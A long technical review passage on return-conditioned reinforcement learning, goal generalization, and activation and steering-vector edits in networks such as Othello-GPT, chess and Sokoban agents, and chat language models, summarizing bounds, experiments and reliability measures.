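Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a request succeeds, or nearly does, under three conditions. The data must contain enough runs that achieve the requested return from each starting state, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the target must fall by exactly the reward received. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most

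$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]$ | The return requested at the start, averaged over starting states |
| $J(\pi_f)$ | The return the policy achieves on average |
| $\epsilon$ | The largest chance, at any step, that the outcome differs from the usual one |
| $\alpha_f$ | Return coverage: the smallest share of runs, from any starting state, that achieved the requested return |
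| $H$ | The number of steps in a run |

Suppose runs last 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If a tenth of the runs achieved the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If one run in a thousand did, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing because it is far above the highest possible return. In a fully deterministic environment, the bound is zero whenever $\alpha_f$ is above zero.

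Chance can keep a policy from meeting its target return, because lucky and skilful runs with the same return are labelled identically in training. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100. A policy given a target of 100 takes the gamble, because only the gamble ever produced 100, and gets an average return of 1.

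A second theorem covers networks that learn from limited data and make errors. It bounds how far the trained policy $\hat\pi_f$ falls below the ideal one:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

Here $L$ is the network's average prediction error on the data. $C_f$ is a version of the concentrability coefficient that compares the ideal policy with the data state by state. The return coverage $\alpha_f$ must now hold in every state, not only at the start. The theorem therefore requires the data to cover both the states and the requests within each state, and ample coverage of one cannot make up for having none of the other.

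Brandfonbrener and colleagues separated the effect of the reward from the effect of which states the data covers. In their experiment, a point moved on a plane with a goal in the centre, and the data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They collected the data the same way each time but changed the reward. Return-conditioned policies did well when the reward faded gradually with distance from the goal, but struggled when only the goal gave a reward. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no random walk ended with a positive total, and the policies never learned to achieve a positive return. The walks passed through the same places in all three cases, so the states visited cannot explain the difference.

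Return coverage can also become extremely small in long tasks. In another of their examples, after the better first action, the recorded policy has a 0.1 probability at each step of continuing to collect rewards. The network favors that action only when the requested return is above $H/2$, which fewer than one run in $10^{H/2}$ achieves. For a 20-step task, that is fewer than one run in ten billion, even though the data contain every individual step many times.

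### Every step but no whole run

The condition can fail completely even in a tiny deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with three states, two-step runs, and data from two sources. The best plan from $s_0$ is to move to $s_2$ and take the good action there, which earns a reward of 1.

| Recorded runs | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those starting at $s_0$ | Move to $s_2$ | Bad action | 0 |
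| The other half starting at $s_0$ | The other action | No reward | 0 |
| Those starting at $s_1$ | Move to $s_2$ | Good action | 1 |

The data contain both steps of the best plan, but no run from $s_0$ has a return of 1. If the operator requests 1 at $s_0$, the formula divides zero by zero and the policy is undefined. If the operator requests 0, the agent moves to $s_2$ half the time. It has received no reward, so its target is still 0. Every recorded run that passed through $s_2$ with a return of 0 took the bad action there, so the agent takes it too.

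An operator could request 0 at $s_0$ and then switch to 1 at $s_2$, which would succeed half the time, but the operator would have to know the answer in advance. Switching would not work for a policy that reads the whole history, because no recorded run that reached $s_2$ from $s_0$ took the good action there. Methods that calculate the value of each step from the value of the next state, such as Q-learning, solve the problem easily. They assign a value of 1 to the good action at $s_2$, and therefore also to moving from $s_0$ to $s_2$.

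*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) proves that better training cannot fix this in general. For any return-conditioned method that takes only the current state and target as input, there is a deterministic environment where the data include every action in every state and the policy still falls short by at least 0.5. Two environments with different rewards can produce identical return labels, so a method that uses only the labels must fail in one of them.

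A real network always outputs some action, even where the formula is undefined, and might generalize correctly. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) gives a case where it would not. One recorded run reaches the goal by a detour, for a return of −3. Another starts along the shortest route but then goes wrong, for a return of −11. The best path would have a return of −2. When asked for −2, the agent copies the detour because −2 is closer to −3 than to −11.

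Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested generalization with neural networks in a walled version of their point environment. Some recorded runs went up from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS combined the two kinds of run and did almost as well as the methods that calculate values, while the Decision Transformer, which reads the history, failed. When the researchers added runs that went right from the start, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour at the start, which happened to lead to useful states, not by using the requested return.

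A network can still join parts of different runs from its training data. Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks through a graph of 20 nodes, and 15.8 per cent of the paths it then generated combined pieces of different walks. The network also generated its own targets, which were biased towards short paths.

Adding complete runs to the data is a more reliable remedy. Zhou and colleagues built a maze dataset in which the best run scored 71.8 and the shortest route required joining two kinds of run. A Decision Transformer scored 57.2. They then trained a model of the environment on only the original steps, used it to simulate new runs, and trained a return-conditioned policy on those with a predicted return above the best in the data. This policy scored 91.5.

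Text generation may avoid part of the problem. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, point out that adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the environment is deterministic. They also suggest that text has a tree structure, in which case different openings never reach the same state and there are no runs to join. Their models still needed examples of high-scoring responses from the start of each conversation.

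### Requests the Decision Transformer obeyed

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and found that the achieved return was highly correlated with it on every task. The achieved return matched the requested return almost perfectly in the video game Pong and in HalfCheetah and Walker, two simulated running robots. In Seaquest, another video game, the agent exceeded the best return in its data when Chen and colleagues requested a higher one, which they present as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate.

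Comparing it with a similar network that received no target makes that evidence look weaker.

| Game | Target | Target relative to best return in data | Score with target | Score with no target input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | About 1× | 76.9 | 40.9 |
| Pong | 20 | About 1× | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | About 5× | 1,129 | 969 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | About 5× | 2,216 | 2,464 |

If the target was five times the best return in the Seaquest data, that best return was about 290. The network with no target input scored more than three times that, so either the figures use different scales or most of the improvement over the data did not come from the target input. In Qbert, giving the network a target did not help at all. The two clear gains came with targets close to the best return in the data, but four games with three training runs each are too few to establish a pattern.

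The Key-to-Door task gives better evidence that a policy can meet a requested target when its training data include examples of doing so. The agent earns a reward only if it picks up a key in the first room and reaches a door in the third, which random actions achieve 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time when given success as its target, while plain imitation succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time. The model could therefore produce a rare outcome on request when the data contained a few hundred examples of it.

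*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the training objective does not constrain how the policy responds to targets far above anything in the data. Choosing good actions that are absent from the data is also difficult, and *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) finds that the Decision Transformer has limited ability to do so.

### Goals unseen in training

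A target can also be a place or an arrangement of objects. Such a goal can be new because training never paired it with the current state, though it covered both separately, or because the goal lies outside the region that training covered.

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) studied new pairings of places and goals in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. Their agents learned by imitating runs of up to four maze cells, and then had to cross whole mazes. The training goals were places later in the same run. The team also trained a model to predict which places an agent could reach by continuing from one recorded run into another, and used its predictions for half of the training goals.

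| Source of training goals | Average success over four mazes | Success in the largest maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | 31% | 0% |
| Recorded runs, plus generated goals that do not join runs | 37% | 0% |
| Recorded runs, plus generated goals that join runs | 79% | 54% |

The second row shows that extra examples of familiar pairings helped little. The recorded states and actions were the same in every case, so the gain came from pairing them with more distant goals. On robot manipulation tasks, plain imitation succeeded 44 per cent of the time after training on long recordings and 13 per cent after training on recordings of single actions. The same method raised success with the single-action recordings from 13 to 52 per cent.

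New goals are a harder test. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on goals in one region and tested them on goals outside it. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy succeeded on 30 per cent of attempts at the new goals. In a further comparison, replacing its simple network with a transformer lowered this to 20 per cent, while success on familiar goals stayed above 90 per cent, so testing only on familiar goals would have missed the decline.

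One method succeeded 79 per cent of the time on new goals and 97 per cent on familiar ones. For each new situation, it finds a recorded example, calculates how the situation differs from it, and predicts the action from the example and the difference together. A goal outside the training region can therefore be a new combination of a familiar example and a familiar difference. If training contained goals 10 and 20 centimetres away, a goal at 30 centimetres combines the 20-centimetre example with the 10-centimetre difference between the two training goals.

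Jung and colleagues also scored how well the training differences covered the difference that each new situation required. Situations with low scores tended to have larger prediction errors. Developers can calculate this score before deployment, but the team compared it with errors in predicting recorded expert actions, not with success on whole tasks.

### What carries over to edits

None of these guarantees applies to an activation edit or a steering vector. The bounds depend on how often a requested value is paired with each state in the training data, and an activation of +5.5 in channel 55 was never paired with the correct move. If the edited value counts as the request, $\alpha_f$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The edit may still work, just as an agent may still generalize correctly under the theorem on rare distinguishing levels. The maze agent often reached real cheese in places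 where cheese never appeared during training, so a network can respond well without such coverage, but the theorems can't be used to predict where it will.

The reasoning behind the counterexample does carry over to edited agents. An edited agent may have encountered every junction on its path in training and still fail at one where it never had to turn towards such a goal. The walled-environment experiment also suggests testing edits with targets that the agent's default behaviour leads away from.

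An operator could adapt Jung and colleagues' coverage score by checking whether an edit changes activations in a way that resembles natural differences between activations in training. Their theorem would not apply, because it assumes a network that learned to predict actions from such differences.

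## Networks that can be edited far outside their training data

Several other networks don't follow the pattern that the maze results suggest, in which an edit works less well the farther its target is from the training data. The clearest exception is a small network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers edited it to choose moves as if the board were in a position that no legal game can reach.

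### Changing one disc on the internal board

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must place a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares, not the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions.

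To find out whether Othello-GPT tracks the board, the team trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained copy of the model. The team then used the probe to edit Othello-GPT.

1. The operator gives the network a partial game and picks one square to change, for example from white to black. Call the board with this change $B'$.
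2. The forward pass runs normally up to a chosen layer, about halfway through the network.
3. The operator adjusts the activations $x$ for the latest move in small steps, each in the direction that makes the probe report $B'$ more strongly:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L\big(p(x), B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

4. The next layer computes its activations from the edited ones, and the operator repeats step 3 on the result. This continues up to the last layer, which gives the probabilities for the next move.

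Here $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction, $L$ is its error relative to $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The repetition is necessary because later layers also read the activations for earlier moves, which still describe the real board. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour. After further edits, the later layers stopped undoing the change.

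Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced reachable boards and 1,000 that produced boards no legal game can reach. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
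| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong prediction counts twice in this score, because it includes an illegal move and leaves out a legal one. An average of 0.06 therefore means the network made no errors on at least 97 per cent of the impossible boards. A simple distance rule predicts worse results on these boards than on the reachable ones, but the results were no worse.

The team also trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's top choice on test games was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. However, some boards from the excluded games could still have appeared in training, because other orders of moves can lead to them. The test also did not measure how the network responds to edits.

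### A fixed vector works as well

Li and colleagues' method recalculates the edit for every input, which makes it more powerful than a steering vector, but the extra power turned out to be unnecessary. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A linear probe trained this way predicted the board state with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for one trained to predict black or white.

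Each such probe contains three fixed vectors for every square, one each for "mine", "yours" and "empty". To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added the matching vector to the activations at every layer.

| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Gradient method | Added vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing a disc is a demanding test because it leaves one disc too few for the number of moves played. No legal game reaches that board with the same player to move unless a player has skipped a turn.

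The vectors also worked late in the game, where they reduced average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. This is surprising because, in late positions, the network often computes the legal moves in a layer before the full board becomes readable. It may have a second, simpler way of finding legal moves, but its representation of the board still influences its final output.

*MetaOthello* (2026) applied the same kind of edit to networks that had learned more than one version of the rules. Vectors from a probe fitted to games under one version changed boards under a second version nearly as well as vectors fitted to the second version. An intervention can therefore sometimes work on inputs that differ from the examples used to build it.

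The Othello edits are still stronger than the maze edits in one respect, because they act on many layers, whereas Mini and colleagues edited one layer of the maze network. Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers of the Othello network left its predictions largely unchanged. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing one layer had some effect in the original experiment, but argues that control may require editing several because the network builds and uses its board representation across many layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that this representation's influence on moves depends on layer depth and network size. Part of the difference between the Othello and maze results may therefore come from the intervention instead of the training.

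### Impossible boards with familiar parts

An impossible board may still resemble the training data. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run out from its square, and there are at most eight of these. The longest line contains seven other squares, each empty or held by the player to move or the opponent, so it has at most $3^7 = 2{,}187$ patterns. The whole board has about $7 \times 10^{29}$ arrangements of discs. Twenty million games contain roughly a billion positions, enough to include the common line patterns many times but only a tiny fraction of the boards. Changing one disc can therefore make a board impossible even if every line on it is familiar.

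There is good evidence that the network uses these lines. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and measured the effect on the probability of a chosen move. The squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), later research also found individual neurons that apply the rule about trapping discs.

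The impossible positions are therefore probably close to the training data when compared line by line instead of as whole boards. This is similar to the feature coverage described earlier. A maze is harder to break into familiar parts because the correct turn depends on the whole path between the mouse and the cheese.

The two networks also differ in their default behaviour. Othello-GPT learned to give similar probabilities to all legal moves, so an edit has no strongly preferred move to overcome. The maze agent, trained with cheese only near one corner, tends to go to that corner. The Othello results fit either explanation for the difference in control.

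Even Othello-GPT is less reliable in some situations than in others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the released network and found that its top choice was legal in 99.94 per cent of all positions, but in 98.67 per cent of those after a skipped turn. The list of moves does not mark skipped turns, so the network has to infer them.

Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. Most games are long enough to include late moves, so the training data contains many examples from this stage. However, the boards are more varied by then, and the network has a longer list of moves to process. The number of training examples from a stage of the game is therefore a poor guide to reliability at that stage.

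### Networks trained on human games

Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on games by expert players. These cover a narrower range of positions, because experts avoid bad moves.

| | Random games | Expert games |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 20 million | About 112,000 |
| Illegal top choices | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of the two-layer probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The paper gives no success rate for edits to the expert-game network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that the techniques that worked on the random-game network gave poor results on the network trained on human games, as the coverage hypothesis predicts.

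The expert-game network may also lack a single consistent representation of the board for an operator to edit. Cao and colleagues describe tests by Vafa and colleagues in which the network predicted a move after one sequence of moves but rejected the same move after another sequence that led to the same position. When the testers replaced a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games became invalid.

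However, the random set was about 180 times larger, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on different numbers of games. When trained on 20,000 games, with no earlier training on language, all seven made fewer illegal moves if the games were expert ones than if they were random. GPT-2's rate of illegal moves was 17.7 per cent with expert games and 26.8 per cent with random ones. With 2 million random games the rate was still 10.4 per cent, and it fell below 0.1 per cent only with the full set of about 20 million.

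At equal size, random games were not better training data by this measure. But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the same kind of game it was trained on. A model trained on expert games could do well on that test and still fail on boards that experts never reach.

Karvonen suspected that the human-game network had seen too few games, and tested this in chess with 16 million games from Lichess. To delete a piece that the network was about to move, Karvonen subtracted that piece's vector from the activations. In a 16-layer network, this raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. Human games can therefore produce an editable network if there are enough of them. But many chess boards are still possible with one piece removed, so this is a weaker test of editing far outside the training data than the impossible Othello boards.

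The choice of layer had a large effect. When Karvonen edited a single layer of an eight-layer chess network, the edit succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time in the first layer, 85.5 per cent in the fifth and 42.5 per cent in the last. This may partly explain a conflicting result in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026). Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and concluded that in most of them, the board that a probe could read had no causal role in the choice of move. Their probes read the last layer, where Karvonen's edits succeeded about half as often as in the best layer.

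Balogh and Jelasity also played their networks against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, which soon leads to boards unlike those in human games. The table shows how often networks trained only to predict the next token eventually made an illegal move.

| Training games | Games with an illegal move by the network |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% |
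| 16 million human, from Lichess | 10.7% |

The networks trained on human games did better even though the random opponent's moves resembled the other networks' training data. They may have done better because they won sooner and had fewer chances to make a mistake. None of the 24 networks was fully reliable, and opponents that looked for weaknesses could force illegal moves far more often.

#### A vector that works better on unfamiliar boards

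Karvonen also built a difference-of-means vector for playing skill from games by strong and weak players. He tested its effect in games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, using ordinary games and games that opened with 20 random moves. The table gives the 16-layer network's win rate, counting each draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
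|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the vector helped far more on the unfamiliar boards. If the win rates are treated as probabilities, adding it raised the log-odds of winning by about 1.3 after random openings and by only 0.1 in ordinary games. Subtracting it had a larger effect in ordinary games, where it lowered the log-odds by 2.8, compared with 1.2 after random openings.

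Karvonen's explanation is that the network estimates the players' skill to predict their moves. A probe classified 99.4 per cent of the games that opened with random moves as low-skill. Adding the vector can correct that estimate, but there is little to correct in an ordinary game. The vector's effect therefore depends on the network's existing estimate of the property being edited, and that estimate can matter more than the input's distance from the training data.

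### Changing a Sokoban agent's plans

The Othello and chess networks learned to predict moves, but the maze agent learned from reward. So did the Sokoban agent that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has three layers with memory and runs all of them three times before each move.

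Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two predictions from the 32 activations that each layer holds for each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Together, the predictions for all the squares form a readable plan.

The team designed levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. To change the plan, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at each step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows results over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

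| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Base probability cannot explain these results, because the agent departed from its default behavior in every success. The random vectors also worked sometimes, which suggests that almost any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it.

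The operator also specified more of the route than in the maze experiments, where the edit supplied only a destination and the network had to find the way there. The Sokoban edit ruled out one route and marked the start of the other. Without the "never" vectors, success fell, especially for the agent's own path. Strengthening the vectors helped only up to a point, after which success fell. Bush and colleagues attribute this decline to activations leaving their natural range.

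Other edits helped the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail. In these levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs to enter later. The unedited agent solved none of the 200 levels unless the team made it wait a few steps before moving, which gave it more time to plan. Marking the corridor entrance as part of the agent's path worked well in the second layer. Marking which direction to push the box worked no better than random vectors in that layer, but was much more successful in the third.

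The agent also formed plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including levels with five or six boxes and even levels where the agent was missing from the board. When a new wall blocked a planned route, it found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it changed its plan in three of the five examples shown. These are selected examples, and Bush and colleagues read the plans but did not edit them. The agent's ability to plan in unfamiliar levels makes successful edits there plausible but does not demonstrate them.

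### Weight edits and the diversity hypothesis

Researchers have also removed specific abilities from an agent by editing its weights. The agent played CoinRun, the game in which other agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In the third of its five convolutional layers, the researchers found directions in the activations that corresponded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, which are stationary hazards. To blind the agent to one of these objects, they took its direction $v$ and multiplied the next layer's weights by

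$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ before the next layer uses them, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Over 10,000 levels, the edit for buzzsaws raised the share of levels lost to them from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent and barely changed losses to other hazards. The edit for enemies moving left raised losses to them from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. It also raised losses to enemies moving right from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

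The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edit had about 39 per cent of the effect of making them invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The results are also averages over ordinary levels, so they do not show whether the edits would work in unusual ones.

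The researchers could make these edits only because they had found directions with a recognizable meaning. They proposed a diversity hypothesis, which holds that such features tend to appear if and only if training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. For example, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws them with only a few visual patterns. The researchers found clear features for objects but not for finer visual details.

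To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on several different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two people then judged whether eight features of each network were interpretable. The table gives averages calculated from the published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
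| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

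The later Othello work gives it some indirect support, since probes decoded the board more accurately in the network trained on more, and more varied, games. The work also shows that a feature can look uninterpretable because researchers are looking for the wrong concept. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on the same network where probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect.

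Even if the hypothesis is correct, an interpretable feature does not guarantee control. Channel 55 of the maze network is easy to interpret, but editing it worked much better for some squares than for others. Training varied the position of the cheese far less than the walls, and that limited variation may have been enough to produce a clear feature but not reliable control.

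## How the effect of a steering vector varies across prompts

A language model's input space is the set of possible prompts, and a region of it is a kind of prompt, such as questions about money or conversations that open with a particular instruction. Researchers have measured the effect of steering vectors on many thousands of prompts and found large differences. Much of this variation is between prompts of the same kind, so training coverage is a less obvious explanation here than in the maze.

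### Measuring steerability and anti-steering

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a measure that later studies adopted. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer, $y_+$, shows the target behaviour and the other, $y_-$, does not. If the behaviour is short-sightedness, for example, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and $y_+$ is the 10 dollars. The model's preference for the target answer on prompt $x$ is the difference between the two logits:

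$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Preference is the log-odds of choosing the target answer over the other one. The team added the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the average preference at each strength. Steerability is the slope of that line. If the average preference is −1.0 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2.0 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 4.5.

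Each prompt also has its own slope. If the slope is negative, adding the vector moves the model away from the target answer, and the prompt is called anti-steerable. The average slope can be well above zero even when many prompts are anti-steerable. For example, if two-thirds of the prompts have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average is 1.

### Large differences between similar prompts

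Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets covering traits such as narcissism, political opinions and willingness to be shut down. They built each vector from 40 per cent of a dataset's questions and tested it on another 50 per cent. Although the test prompts were of the same kind as the examples used to build the vector, slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. In some, including one on short-sightedness, the slopes formed two separate clusters.

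Part of the variation came from how the question labelled its answers. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B", and the same was true of "Yes" and "No". The team had balanced the labels in the examples, so the vectors should not simply have encoded a preference for one letter. Swapping the labels does not change a question's subject or how much training text covers it, so training coverage of the subject cannot explain this part of the variation. In many datasets, the labels left most of the variation unexplained.

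Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation counts against explanations that depend on a quirk of one model's training. It does not rule out uneven training coverage, because the two models probably learned from similar text and could share the same gaps.

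### Transfer to prompts with new instructions

The team then added an instruction to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are watching it, the instruction told the model that it did or did not believe this. The instruction went into the user's message or the system message, which sets the model's general role before the conversation starts. The four shifts were as follows.

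| Prompts used to build the vector | Prompts used to test it |
|---|---|
| Standard | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Standard | User message discourages the behaviour |
| System message encourages the behaviour | User message discourages it |
| System message discourages the behaviour | User message encourages it |

Steerability on the familiar prompts predicted steerability on the shifted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. The slopes were lower on average after the shift, especially for Qwen. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they show that behaviours that are easy to steer under one instruction tend to be easy to steer under another, but not that the same individual prompts succeed or fail under both.

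To measure transfer separately, the team divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built from the new prompts. For example, slopes of 0.9 and 1.2 give a ratio of 0.75. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, but the link was weak. The rank correlations between the ratio and the difference in unsteered preference were −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, which correspond to about 7 and 21 per cent of the variation in rank.

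Tan and colleagues see this as a problem because operators often want a vector to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the result slightly more strongly, as better transfer where the model already expresses the target behaviour. The measurement does not quite establish that, because it compares two settings with each other, and two settings in which the model firmly rejects the behaviour would also count as similar.

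These instructions differ from the examples used to build the vector, but they may still be familiar to the model, because a chat model's training contains many instructions about what role to play. The experiment therefore tests how far a vector generalizes beyond its own examples, and provides little evidence about regions of the input space that the model's training didn't cover.

Steering has looked no more dependable on more realistic tasks. Cai and colleagues found that steering gains on reasoning problems did not consistently transfer to a different distribution of problems. On instruction following, ordinary prompting outperformed every steering method they reported in all three models they tested.

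### Predicting which behaviours a vector can control

Later work explained much of the difference between datasets by looking at the examples used to build each vector. Braun studied 36 datasets of the same kind in Llama-2-7b-Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 prompts. Braun counted a prompt as anti-steerable if adding the vector at strength 1 lowered the preference for the target answer. About a third of all prompts were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

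Two properties of the examples predicted these differences. The first is directional agreement. The steering vector is the average of the activation differences within each pair of examples. When these activation differences point in nearly the same direction, the average represents them well, and steering tends to be stronger and more reliable. When they point in many directions, the average may resemble few of them.

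The second is separation, which measures how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. The two groups did not overlap for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but overlapped heavily for the hardest.

A shortage of examples does not seem to be the main cause. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so adding more questions of the same kind would have changed these vectors very little.

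Braun also found that other methods could separate the examples of a hard-to-steer behaviour along a different direction. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that averaging misses it. The analysis fitted 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of points, even with random labels. Separation on new examples would be better evidence.

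#### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personality and attitudes, five truthfulness and seven safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative examples. The trace, Tr, adds up the variances of all the activations within one group.

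The signal-to-noise ratio counts variation in all directions, including those orthogonal to the steering vector. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 1). The vector is then (2, 0), and its squared length is 4. If both activations have a variance of 0.5 in each group, the traces are 1 and 1, and the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the second activation's variance is instead 7.5 in each group, the traces rise to 8 and 8, and the ratio falls to 0.25. Braun's measure of separation would stay the same, because the groups are equally far apart along the steering vector in both cases.

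The table shows how closely the ratio and directional agreement tracked the slope in each model.

| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

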